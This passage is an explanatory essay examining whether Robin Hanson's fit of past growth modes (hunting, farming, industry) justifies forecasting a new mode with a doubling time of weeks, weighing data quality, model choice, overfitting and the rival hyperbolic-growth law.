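# Can three past growth transitions justify predicting a fourth?

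## What the forecast says and how it was made

World output took more than two hundred thousand years to double while people lived by hunting and gathering, about nine hundred years under farming, and fifteen to twenty years in recent decades. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) that these changes in speed have a good deal in common. If another such change is possible and resembles the earlier ones, the economy might come to double in weeks or even days.

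The argument for expecting another acceleration in growth does not require identifying the invention that would cause it. It rests on the record of past accelerations, and on the thought that people who lived before farming or before industry would have found an accurate forecast of what followed absurd. But the record has only two clear cases, or three if one counts the change from the slow growth of animal brains to the spread of early humans, which is very little to forecast from.

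### Output, doubling times and growth modes

Gross world product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Economists can calculate it from national statistics for the last century or two. For earlier periods, they infer it mainly from population estimates. Most people then lived close to subsistence, so a more productive economy led to a larger population and hardly any rise in income per head.

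Growth is exponential when output rises by the same percentage every year. Open Philanthropy puts world output in 2019 at $74 trillion, twice that of 2000. Doubling in 19 years means growing about 3.7 percent a year. At that rate, output would reach $148 trillion in 2038 and $296 trillion in 2057. The amount added each year would keep increasing, but the doubling time (the number of years output takes to double) would stay at 19 years. A doubling time of 900 years corresponds to growth of about 0.08 percent a year. An economy growing that slowly would go from 1,000 units one year to 1,000.8 the next, a change too small for anyone living in it to notice.

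A growth mode is a long period in which output grows at a roughly constant exponential rate, and a growth transition is the change from one mode to a much faster one. The size of the jump is the number of times the doubling time halves. If the doubling time falls from 900 years to 14, it has halved six times (450, 225, 112, 56, 28, 14), so the jump size is 6 and growth is 64 times faster. Each further halving doubles the growth rate, so a jump of 7 means growth is 128 times faster and a jump of 8 means it is 256 times faster.

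The length of an era can also be measured in doublings of output instead of years. By Hanson's reckoning, output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven or eight times under farming, even though hunting lasted about two million years and farming less than seven thousand. Much of the appeal of his argument comes from similarities like this, which don't appear when eras are measured in years.

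### The data

Hanson started from a history of world product that Bradford De Long, an economic historian at Berkeley, assembled in 1998. De Long combined standard output statistics for recent times with population estimates for earlier times. He estimated output from population using a simple linear relation between population growth and output per person, which seems to hold when people are poor. His population figures back to 10,000 BC came from a published atlas of world population. For earlier dates he had only three estimates, all from one author and forty years old.

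Hanson replaced those three with two newer estimates. One, from geneticists, put the population at about ten thousand in two million BC. The other put it at about half a million at some point between one million and 500,000 BC, and Hanson entered it at 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 points and measures output as the number of people it could support at subsistence.

Fifty-two of the 54 points fall within the last twelve thousand years, so the growth rate for hunting rests on very little data. Hanson elsewhere gives a population of about four million on the eve of farming. Growth from ten thousand people to four million is 8.6 doublings, which over two million years gives a doubling time of about 230,000 years, close to the figure in both of his models. The fitted rate is therefore roughly the average rate between the two endpoints. The geneticists said only that they could not reject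 steady exponential growth in between.

Hanson also wanted a period of growth before hunting, and he used the growth of animal brains. Since animals first became common in the fossil record about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal has doubled roughly every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size has doubled roughly every 50 million. Together these imply that the largest brains doubled every 34 million years, about 16 times in all. He acknowledged that this is not obviously growth in world product, but including it gives the argument three past transitions to learn from instead of two.

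### Two ways to fit the curve

The simplest way to turn a sequence of modes into a formula is to let each mode be an exponential curve and add the curves together. Early on, the slow mode is much the largest and sets the pace. A faster one grows inside it, too small to affect the total, until it overtakes. Hanson fitted such a sum to the series by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of output. Four exponentials gave an average error of 1.8 percent; three gave a visibly worse fit. (The best hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate rises with output until it reaches infinity at a finite date, had an average error of 10 percent.) These are the results in the May 2000 version of the paper, with the brain era added for comparison:

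| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Jump size | Era length (doublings) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain growth | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 | more than 6.3 |

Hanson had no good interpretation of the mode with the 58-year doubling time. He thought it appeared only because a plain sum cannot change growth rate slowly enough to match the industrial revolution, so he tried a formula that allows slower transitions.

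Economists call it a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, combination. In words: raise the output of each mode to some power *a*, add the results, and take the *a*-th root of the total. In symbols, for an old mode *x* and a new mode *y*:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, this is the plain sum again. When *a* is very large, it is just the larger mode, so the economy switches instantly. As *a* falls towards zero, the change slows without limit. The value of *a* has this effect because the combination's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is y^a / (x^a + y^a). When the new mode is twice the size of the old, its weight is 84 percent if *a* is 2.4 but under 52 percent if *a* is 0.094.

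Those two values are the ones Hanson estimated. He combined hunting with farming, then combined the result with industry, and got an average error of 1.7 percent from three modes. The May 2000 version gives:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Jump size | Era length (doublings) | CES power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain growth | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | 16 | unknown |
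| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 | unknown |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Hanson took a power above 1 to mean that the new way of living replaced the old, as when farmers competed with hunters for the same land and labour. He took a power below 1 to mean that old and new helped each other, as when better farming freed workers for factories. On these numbers, the weight on farming rose from 10 to 90 percent in about 2,400 years, or under three farming doubling times. The same change for industry would take about 430 years, or nearly seventy industrial doubling times, and the world would now be halfway through it.

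That explains the table's doubling time of 6.3 years, which means growth of almost 12 percent a year, a rate the world economy has never sustained. In the CES model, industrial growth is still rising towards that rate, and the 15-year doubling time that Hanson observed in 2000 is a blend of that rate and the farming rate. The fitted values imply that output should have doubled in about 13 years after 2000, but by Open Philanthropy's figures it took 19.

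The two models have the same number of adjustable parameters, eight by a simple count, but the CES model's total squared error is 8.5 percent smaller. Hanson called that improvement modest. He preferred the CES model anyway, presumably because every mode in it has a name. He also refitted both models using only the data up to 1900 and compared their predictions with what happened next. World output grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum of exponentials came close, predicting 35-fold growth. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the arrival of industry at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the final industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years, and Hanson concluded that the method is better at predicting growth rates than timing.

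### From the tables to a doubling time in weeks

The CES table gives jump sizes of 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 doublings, which means hunting grew about 155 times faster than brains had, farming 246 times faster than hunting, and industry 144 times faster than farming. The forecast comes from dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by 246, 155 and 144, which gives new doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

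Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The estimate is precise only because the three jumps are close in size, and how close they are depends on the choice of model. In the sum of exponentials, the jumps are 7.2, 8.1, 3.9 and 1.9. Dividing the 15-year doubling time by the corresponding speed-ups gives 0.1, 0.05, 1 and 4 years. This model fits the same 54 points nearly as well, so the data allow doubling times from under three weeks to four years. A reader who finds the unnamed 58-year mode implausible has some reason to discard the slower figures, but the data alone do not require this.

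At the fast end of Hanson's forecast, the economy would double every 2.3 weeks and grow nearly seven million-fold in a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) collect recent predictions from people close to the AI industry. These range from 10 to 15 percent a year up to 100 percent, which is one doubling a year, compared with more than twenty in Hanson's fast case. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 percent a year is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

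Hanson sketched how the change might look if it were proportionally as gradual as the industrial revolution. Growth would run a few percent above its usual rate for a year, which could look like an ordinary good year. Within six years of that first sign, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had since two million BC.

### How the claim has shifted

Hanson's predicted doubling time has changed over the years, and so has his stated confidence in it. In June 1998 he announced the idea in a mailing-list post titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, giving a doubling time of between one month and four years. By April 2000 he had shortened this to weeks, and Hanson (2000) called it "a fantastic and radical prediction". In the May version he still gave weeks, and wrote that the world economy would "likely" see such a change within a century.

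Hanson forecast faster growth, but more tentatively, in the abstract of the December 2000 version, where he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time in days. In the summary of the later text, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, the economy "could" see a doubling time of roughly two weeks or less.

In 2008 Hanson restated the argument for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He wrote that past transitions had made growth 60 to 250 times faster, so an economy that doubled every 15 years might soon double in a week to a month. The arithmetic is a little loose, because dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks and dividing it by 60 gives three months. The printed range fits better with the 6.3-year doubling time of the earlier CES model, but in that model industry grew 144 times faster than farming,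 not 60. The corrected forecast is slower but still extraordinary.

At the start of the published article, Hanson said he expected a discontinuity "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, he said this was a bit too bold. His last draft had said only that such a discontinuity "may" come and would be "just as dramatic" as those two. The draft is closer to what the method can support, because the method assumes that the next jump will be about as large as the earlier ones.

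Later versions of the forecast also differ. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected the economy to shift "within a century or so" to doubling every month or faster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, written by a critic, quotes a more cautious version, in which the shift comes within the next few centuries and the economy then doubles every few months or faster.

### Who uses the argument now

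Later works on AI have taken up the reasoning. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* opens with growth modes, and a guide for its readers, *Superintelligence Reading Group*, calls Hanson's paper the seminal work on the subject. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the assumptions behind their safety research, one of which is that AI could speed up its own development. In discussing that assumption, they cite Hanson's paper as a sign that growth might become explosive towards the middle of this century. Hanson's paper is supporting evidence, one of about a dozen works they cite on the point. Some of those works reach the opposite conclusion, and most of the others argue from economic models or expert opinion.

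Other writers draw milder forecasts from the same history. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Crawford observes that annual growth was below a hundredth of a percent in the stone age, a fraction of a percent under agriculture and in single digits under industry. He projects a fourth age of sustained double-digit growth, most likely caused by AI. At that rate the economy would take years to double, whereas Hanson's fitted jumps imply a doubling time of weeks. The forecasts differ entirely because Crawford and Hanson measure the steps between the three eras differently.

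The loosest version of the argument makes no forecast and uses the past only as a precedent. British income per head grew by about 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652 and by about 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly fifteen times faster, so perhaps nobody should rule out another tenfold acceleration. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, describes this version and thinks it overstated, because years of growth at ten times the average were fairly common before industrialization and are much rarer now. Galor (2026), in *The Third Great Transition*, also places AI after the Neolithic and industrial revolutions, but he bases his prediction on a theory of how AI would alter innovation, so his conclusion does not depend on the past jumps being alike.

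### What has to be true

Hanson's forecast does depend on that, and on other assumptions, starting with the assumption that the modes are real. Fitting three exponentials to a series does not prove that history had three growth regimes, and Hanson's two models differ on whether there was another between farming and industry. His reason for believing in modes is that a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, after which it spreads until it sets the growth rate of the whole economy. This explanation is reasonable, but it does not establish how many such thresholds there are.

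The forecast also requires the transitions to be the same kind of event. This is hardest to accept for the step from brains to hunting, where the measure of growth changes from brain size to economic output. The transitions to farming and industry are easier to treat as the same kind, although the CES model makes one sharp and the other very gradual.

The forecast also requires the coming transition to be a draw from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Hanson openly assumed that each transition's jump size and era length come from distributions that do not change over time, so past values serve as samples of future ones. Holden Karnofsky, who finds the forecast reasonable as a best guess, concedes in Cold Takes that there are no very strong reasons to expect the growth modes to follow any particular pattern. An agreed explanation of the earlier transitions would help support the assumption,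 but the guide to Bostrom's book reports that there isn't one.

The forecast also assumes that growth will not reach a fundamental limit before the next jump, and the 54 data points provide no evidence about where such limits lie. Hanson allowed that the economy might already be near the fastest growth that is physically possible, in which case past jumps would be no guide to the next. His own numbers imply that growth must reach a limit at some point. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, an era of seven to sixteen doublings, like the earlier ones, would last only four to nine months, and another jump of the same size would then cut the doubling time to a few hours. Hanson thought it very likely that growth would run into fundamental limits within, at most, a few decades of the next transition.

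## Deciding what counts as a growth mode

Hanson's count of past growth transitions has changed. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy had already gone through "at least three", which would make the next one at least the fourth. In IEEE Spectrum eight years later, he wrote that the next would be "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth". The lower number counts only the changes to farming and to industry as past transitions. The higher number adds two earlier changes, from the growth of the universe to the growth of animal brains, and from brains to human hunters. He called our ability to identify those two very speculative.

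The count matters because the two ends of the record fix the total speed-up. In Hanson's sum of exponentials, the doubling time fell from 34 million years for brains to 15 years for industry, which is 21.1 halvings. The more transitions share those halvings, the smaller the average jump and the slower the forecast:

| Modes counted | Past transitions | Average jump | Next doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
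| Brains, hunting, farming, unnamed, industry | 4 | 5.3 | 20 weeks |
| Brains, hunting, farming, industry | 3 | 7.0 | 6 weeks |
| Hunting, farming, unnamed, industry | 3 | 4.6 | 32 weeks |
| Hunting, farming, industry | 2 | 7.0 | 6 weeks |

Merging the unnamed mode, which has a 58-year doubling time, into the industrial revolution therefore makes the predicted growth at least three times faster, even though the data are the same. After that merger, leaving out brains barely changes the average but reduces the number of past cases from three to two.

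### The start of hunting

Hanson's data do not show the change from brains to hunting. His series begins in two million BC, when hunting is already the growth mode, and he had no earlier population figures that could show growth speeding up. He calculated the jump from two different quantities, dividing the doubling time for the size of the largest animal brains by the doubling time for the human population.

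The brain figure combines growth in relative brain size with growth in body mass, and it gives a jump to hunting of about 7.2. Relative brain size alone would have given 7.8, and body mass alone would have given 8.3. All three are close to Hanson's jump from hunting to farming, so this choice makes little difference.

Using animal anatomy at all is harder to defend. Hanson reasoned that an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. That makes large brains a precondition for economic growth, but there were many other preconditions, and they presumably grew at different rates.

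### The start of farming

Hanson's two models date the point when farming overtook hunting to 4700 BC and 4856 BC. These dates are for the world as a whole, but the world did not switch all at once. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* gives the example of Abu Hureyra, an early farming site in Syria, where residents were growing cereals while almost everyone else was still gathering and hunting. Foragers continued to occupy all of Australia and large parts of the Americas, Africa and Asia until quite recently. A world total can rise smoothly even if each region changed abruptly, because the regions changed at different times.

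Regional evidence comes mainly from radiocarbon dating. Larger populations leave behind more charcoal, bone and seeds, so archaeologists add up the dated remains from each period and use the total as a rough index of population. Ben Garfinkel reviewed several of these datasets in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), a critique of the idea that growth accelerated steadily throughout history. David Roodman, who built Open Philanthropy's model of long-run growth, disagreed with much of the critique but liked this part best. He thought the datasets suggested that farming brought distinct accelerations in various regions, as industry did later.

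Population did surge in some regions when farming arrived. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports a marked rise in the central Mediterranean when farming arrived there about 8,100 years ago, with a peak some six centuries later. But a growth mode requires a lasting change in the growth rate, which is harder to find over longer periods and larger areas. For Europe and the Near East together, *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C predicts levels of genetic admixture among European early farmers* finds nearly continuous exponential growth of about 0.04 percent a year, with no long-term departure from the pre-farming trend. The population index was above that trend for about 500 years while farming was spreading through Europe. If it then returned to the trend, farming raised the population for a time without starting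 a faster growth mode.

*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* estimates that world population grew at a long-term rate of 0.04 percent a year for most of the last 12,000 years, which means it doubled about every 1,700 years. Hanson's hunters doubled every 224,000 years, so growth would still have accelerated, with a jump size of about 7. But the paper also finds that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers living at the same time, so the cause would have to be something other than farming, such as the warmer climate after the last ice age. Hanson's number would still hold, but he would lose one of the two best examples supporting his expectation that a new way of producing things will cause the next jump.

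The radiocarbon evidence is too weak to settle this. Researchers usually give every occupied site the same weight, although a forager camp probably held fewer people than a farming village. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* tries to correct for this difference by using community sizes from 20 foraging and 72 farming societies that ethnographers have described. Without some such correction, the index understates how much population rose when farmers replaced foragers. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated the evidence with Garfinkel, expected that after a closer look he would not trust radiocarbon counts at all for periods when people were changing how they lived and what they left behind.

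Christiano also objected to how these studies date the transition. In each series, a population surge coincides with a pivotal event, but the event differs from one series to the next. Several papers attribute the surge to the start of "intensive agriculture". Christiano asked whether that term was well defined, since people in most of the regions had farmed for some time before the surge and nobody had explained why intensive farming began when it did. It looked to him as though its start had been dated to when output began to rise. If so, the finding that intensive agriculture coincided with faster growth is true by definition. Garfinkel conceded that he did not know how far this was the case. Researchers can avoid this circularity by dating the change from evidence unrelated to population, such as the remains of domesticated plants, and only then looking at the growth rate.

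### The start of industry

The records for industry are much better, but the boundary is no clearer. In the sum-of-exponentials model, the unnamed mode takes over in 1730 and industry in 1903. The CES model has no unnamed mode, and industry takes over there in 2020.

Hanson saw the difficulty with the 2020 date. If the old mode is farming and the new one is industry, the date implies that farming still made up half of the world economy in 2020, which is too large a share. For the date to make sense, he wrote, much of the economy outside farming has to belong to the old mode. He therefore looked for another activity that might mark out the new mode. He reasoned that it should have been growing at its own fast rate long before it was large enough to affect the total, and he suggested science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took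 about a century to double. Important discoveries had doubled in number every 20 years and American engineers every 10.

This is a good way to test for a mode because it uses evidence from outside the output series. But Hanson's version of the test was easy to pass. He was looking for anything that doubled every 6 to 15 years, and different measures of scientific activity grow at such different rates that one of them was likely to qualify. Hanson himself said that the match only weakly supported his suggestion.

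Economic historians disagree about when modern growth began even in Britain, the country they have studied most. The traditional date is about 1800. Later studies moved it back to the early eighteenth century, to about 1500, or, in one set of estimates, to 1270, the first year in the data. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025), the most careful recent attempt to date it, estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870, meaning how much the economy produced from given amounts of land, labour and capital.

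The method relies on wages and population, two of the best-recorded series for the period. Plague halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose because labour was scarce. Wages fell again as the population recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, as one would expect if productivity had not changed. Later in the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, which requires higher productivity.

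Bouscasse and colleagues used the size of the wage response to the Black Death to estimate how far population alone would move wages, and they counted the rest of the change in wages as productivity growth. They found none before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. England's productivity growth therefore sped up twice, about two centuries apart. These estimates cover only England and measure productivity rather than output, but the pattern looks more like Hanson's model with an intermediate mode than the one without. That mode might be the early modern surge in Europe and China, much of which Garfinkel attributes to larger markets and new crops, neither of which required industry.

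The size of the English acceleration also depends on the model. Steam power made land less important because coal replaced energy that had come from plants and animals. Bouscasse and colleagues allow for this in their main estimate, and find that growth was two and a half times as fast after 1800 as before. When they hold the role of land fixed, growth rises about fivefold, from 3 percent a decade to 16 percent. The earlier change, around 1600, can't be given a definite size in doublings, because their range for growth before 1600 runs from slightly below zero to 1 percent a decade, and a rise from zero to 2 percent would be infinitely many doublings.

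### How good the early population figures are

For most of history, Hanson's output series is a population series in different units. De Long took his population figures, which go back to 10,000 BC, from the sources that the economist Michael Kremer had used in 1993, chiefly the 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, describes the atlas's pre-1500 figures for most countries as little more than guesses. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

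That period covers most of the farming era. If one author filled in its data by assuming smooth growth, a smooth exponential will fit well because of that assumption. Adding more dates from the same source would not make the fit better evidence of how growth actually happened.

Christiano pointed out how easily such errors change a growth rate. Suppose the accepted figures show population growing two and a half times between AD 1 and 1500, doubling about every 1,100 years. If the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times the accepted figure, the doubling time becomes about 2,000 years. He thought the real errors could easily be larger.

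Such errors matter less over a whole era. Output doubled 7.6 times under farming in the CES model, so an error of a factor of two at one end changes the jump size by only about 0.2. Even a large error in the figure of ten thousand people in two million BC, which comes from genetic evidence, has a limited effect. A commenter on Garfinkel's post explained that geneticists estimate an "effective" population, a measure of genetic diversity that can be far below the number of people alive and can fall while that number rises. If there were a hundred thousand people, hunters doubled every 376,000 years, and the jumps into and out of hunting become 6.5 and 8.7. The forecast from those two jumps then widens from between 1.3 and 2.1 weeks to between 0.8 and 3.6 weeks, but it remains just as extraordinary.

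Uneven growth during the hunting era would be a bigger problem. Suppose half of the hunters' 8.6 doublings came in the last 100,000 years before farming. Population would have been doubling every 23,000 years when farming began, and farming would have made growth about 25 times faster instead of 246 times. There would also be an extra transition within the hunting era. Hanson had only two figures for the time before 10,000 BC, so the data cannot rule this out.

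AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reuses De Long's series without checking it in depth and concludes that its findings do not seem sensitive to the oldest figures. That is reasonable for showing that growth has sped up enormously. Hanson's forecast relies more heavily on the same numbers, because it depends on where the boundaries between growth modes fall and on growth being steady within each mode.

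### Explaining old facts and predicting new ones

Hanson chose his modes after seeing the data. Philosophers call this accommodation, as opposed to prediction, where the theory comes before the data. They have long disagreed about whether the order matters, since the theory and the data are the same either way.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) that whether a theory predicted the data or was fitted to them afterwards matters only indirectly. Someone who already has all the data can keep adding adjustable parameters until a curve fits the noise too, and such a curve will forecast badly. Someone who predicts data not yet seen cannot do this, so success is a sign that the theory has not been overfitted. On this view, fitting a theory to known data is harmless if the theorist has guarded against overfitting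 in another way, such as penalising each extra parameter.

Peter Lipton emphasized in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that a theorist who knows the answer has a motive to bend the theory towards it, perhaps without noticing, and that outsiders may find it hard to tell how much the theory was bent. Hanson adopted the CES formula openly, after the sum of exponentials had given him a mode he could not interpret. The change replaced jumps of 3.9 and 1.9 with a single jump of 7.2, close to the other two. His choice was sensible, since real transitions can be gradual and economists use the CES formula widely. But the similarity of the three jumps, the most striking part of his result, appeared only after this change.

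Roger White argues in *The Epistemic Advantage of Prediction over Accommodation* (2003) that if a theory was built to match the facts, the builder's intention is enough to explain why it matches. But if a theory matches facts its builder did not have, the match would be a coincidence unless the builder's way of choosing theories tends to lead to true ones.

Hanson comes closest to making a prediction when he refits his models using only data up to 1900. The result is awkward for him, because the sum of exponentials, which included an extra mode he didn't want, did much better than the CES model he preferred. Even its forecast was only partly a prediction, because he already knew how the twentieth century had turned out when he decided how many modes to use.

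### Which categories reach into the future

A theory can avoid overfitting and still extend the wrong pattern. Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) illustrates this with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support two predictions about emeralds first examined after that date, that they will be green and that they will be blue. Nobody accepts the second prediction, but rejecting it requires some reason beyond the observations for projecting "green" into the future rather than "grue".

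Hanson's estimates of when the next transition will come face a practical version of this problem. He assumed that each era contains a similar amount of growth, but there are two natural ways to measure that growth, and both describe the past equally well. The first counts how many times each new mode doubled world output. By that measure, the CES model puts the end of the industrial era at 1976 or 1996, judging by the hunting and farming eras, so the measure had already failed when Hanson published it. The second counts how many times each mode itself doubled while it was the largest, which gives 2067 or 2075.

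Goodman's own answer was that people should prefer "entrenched" categories, meaning those with a good record of use in earlier forecasts. This suggests the best reply on Hanson's behalf, which is that he did not invent the categories of foraging, farming and industry to suit his curves. He cites the economic historian Carlo Cipolla, who had divided world history in this way by 1967, and the ecologist Edward Deevey, who had drawn population growth as a series of steps in 1960. Historians can also tell the eras apart without looking at growth rates. Farmers grow their food, unlike foragers, and industrial economies run on fossil fuels, whereas farming economies relied on plants, animals, wind and water. Hanson's choice of eras is therefore much less suspect than it would be if he had searched freely for breaks.

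The reply is a strong defense of the three names, but it does not cover everything Hanson needs. No historian's scheme included the era of brain growth or dated industry's takeover to 2020. The historians' categories were not wholly independent of the numbers either, since Deevey was also the source of the oldest population figures until Hanson replaced them. Christiano added that people take the three-mode model seriously mainly because of a folk sense that farming and industry were sudden breaks. He thought Garfinkel could not rely on that folk sense to promote the model while dismissing old population estimates as guesswork.

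Hanson also notes that many of those who had drawn such steps before him saw each one as a burst of growth followed by rough stability, rather than as a period of constant growth. Someone projecting that pattern would also expect another burst, but one that levels off, and would have no steady doubling time to extrapolate from the earlier bursts.

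## Testing separate modes against one accelerating curve

In Hanson's model, the growth rate stays steady for long stretches and then jumps. The main rival model is a single law under which the growth rate rises whenever output does, so farming and industry are the middle and later parts of one steepening curve. If this law is right, there are no separate transitions whose sizes could help predict the next one.

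### A growth rate that rises with output

In symbols, the law is

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is output, s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. When B is 0, Y^B equals 1 at any size, so growth is exponential. When B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Growth with B above zero is usually called hyperbolic.

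Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes only 1/2^B as long. Starting from the latest doubling time of 19 years, the law gives:

| B | Successive doubling times (years) | Output becomes infinite after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19, 19, 19, 19, ... | never |
| 0.55 | 19, 13, 8.9, 6.1, ... | 60 years |
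| 1 | 19, 9.5, 4.8, 2.4, ... | 38 years |

Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because each is shorter than the last by the same proportion. Their total length is the first doubling time divided by (1 − 1/2^B). Solving the equation for output gives

Y = (sB(T − t))^(−1/B)

where T is the date of infinity and T − t is the time left. With B at 0.55, output grows about 3.5-fold every time the time left halves. Nobody in this debate expects output to become infinite. Those who favour the curve think growth will follow it until physical limits get in the way.

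### People and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the law in 1993. If every person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, twice as many people have twice as many ideas. Because any number of people can use an idea at once, technology then improves twice as fast. Near subsistence, better technology raises population rather than incomes, so population grows about as fast as technology does. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population, which is the law with B equal to 1. Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, using a population series from one million years ago to 1960.

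The same feedback can work for output if people invest some of it in better technology. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives an example in which one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to four. With four times as much to reinvest, each input then grows from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. The growth rate rises because of the investment in technology. In the standard growth models of the 1950s, technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the size of the economy, so growth settles to a steady rate.

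Separate modes have no comparably simple mechanism. Roodman wrote that he had seen no compact equation whose solutions produce growth in episodes. Hanson's formula also has an odd implication if taken literally. Its exponentials have no starting dates, so every later revolution would already have been under way among our ape-like ancestors, as Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. With a doubling time of 15 years, industrial output in AD 1 would have been about 10^38 times smaller than in 1903, far less than one person's work. Hanson's suggestion that a new mode needs an economy of a certain size solves this problem, but the formula he fitted doesn't include these thresholds.

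Kremer's mechanism has difficulties too. He found that among societies cut off from each other, those that started with more people advanced faster. But Ege Erdil, a forecaster who favours separate modes, pointed out that the industrial revolution began in Britain, not in China or India, and was slow to reach them. Even within Europe, it began in Britain and the Netherlands, though going by population alone, one would have expected France or Spain. Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer probably overstated how much early growth came from innovation. He also found that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data.

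### A date that has passed

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the law to two thousand years of world population. It fitted very well, and they gave the date of infinite population as Friday 13 November 2026. They evidently chose the day as a joke, but the fitted curve does go to infinity at about that time.

The date has now passed, but the curve stopped fitting long before then. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, eight years after the paper, and had fallen by half by 2020. The likely reason is that richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to a larger population. That breaks Kremer's feedback for population but not necessarily for output, which is why later work concentrates on output. The precedent is still discouraging, because the curve had matched twenty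 centuries of data and went wrong within a decade of the paper.

### Adding chance to the curve

Roodman's paper, which he wrote in 2020 and posted to a preprint server in May 2026, is the most careful version of the single law. He let random events disturb it. Informally, his equation is

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where δ is a constant drag or boost, such as the gradual loss of knowledge. The shocks carry forward. A plague that shrinks the economy also lowers its growth rate, and so delays everything that comes later. When Roodman ran twenty simulated histories from 10,000 BC, one of them took off to infinity by 3000 BC and others had still not done so by AD 5000.

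Roodman fitted the equation to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so an exponential (B = 0) describes the whole period very poorly. Starting from output in 2019, half of his simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 percent range for that median of 16 years either way. Within the model, the chance that a path never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69, but this doesn't measure how far anyone should trust the model.

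Errors in the early data do not change the result much. Roodman raised and lowered the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7, with smaller changes for later dates, and the median year stayed between 2043 and 2050. The result was more troubling when he extended the series back to a million BC, because the fitted model then gave a 98 percent chance that the economy would never take off from its starting point. Roodman preferred to start in 10,000 BC, partly because language, which he dates to 40,000 or 50,000 years ago, had changed how ideas spread. This is a sensible reason, but it allows at least one break in a law that is attractive because it has none. Starting in 10,000 BC also means that his preferred estimate depends little on the change from hunting to farming, because its only figure before 5000 BC is the one for 10,000 BC.

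### Whose errors are smaller

In Hanson's own comparison, his two models had average errors below 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. This gap doesn't settle which kind of model is right, because his models have eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has three, and extra parameters improve a fit.

The Bayesian information criterion, a common correction for extra parameters, adds a penalty for each one equal to the logarithm of the number of data points. If Hanson's averages are treated as typical errors, the five extra parameters add a penalty of about 20, while the better fit improves the score by about 185. The penalty is therefore too small to make the hyperbola the preferred model.

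But this calculation wrongly assumes that the 54 errors are independent. Hanson saw that his main errors came from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years. Only 8 to 24 of these fit in twelve thousand years, so the series holds much less information than 54 independent points would, and fitting eight parameters can use up much of it.

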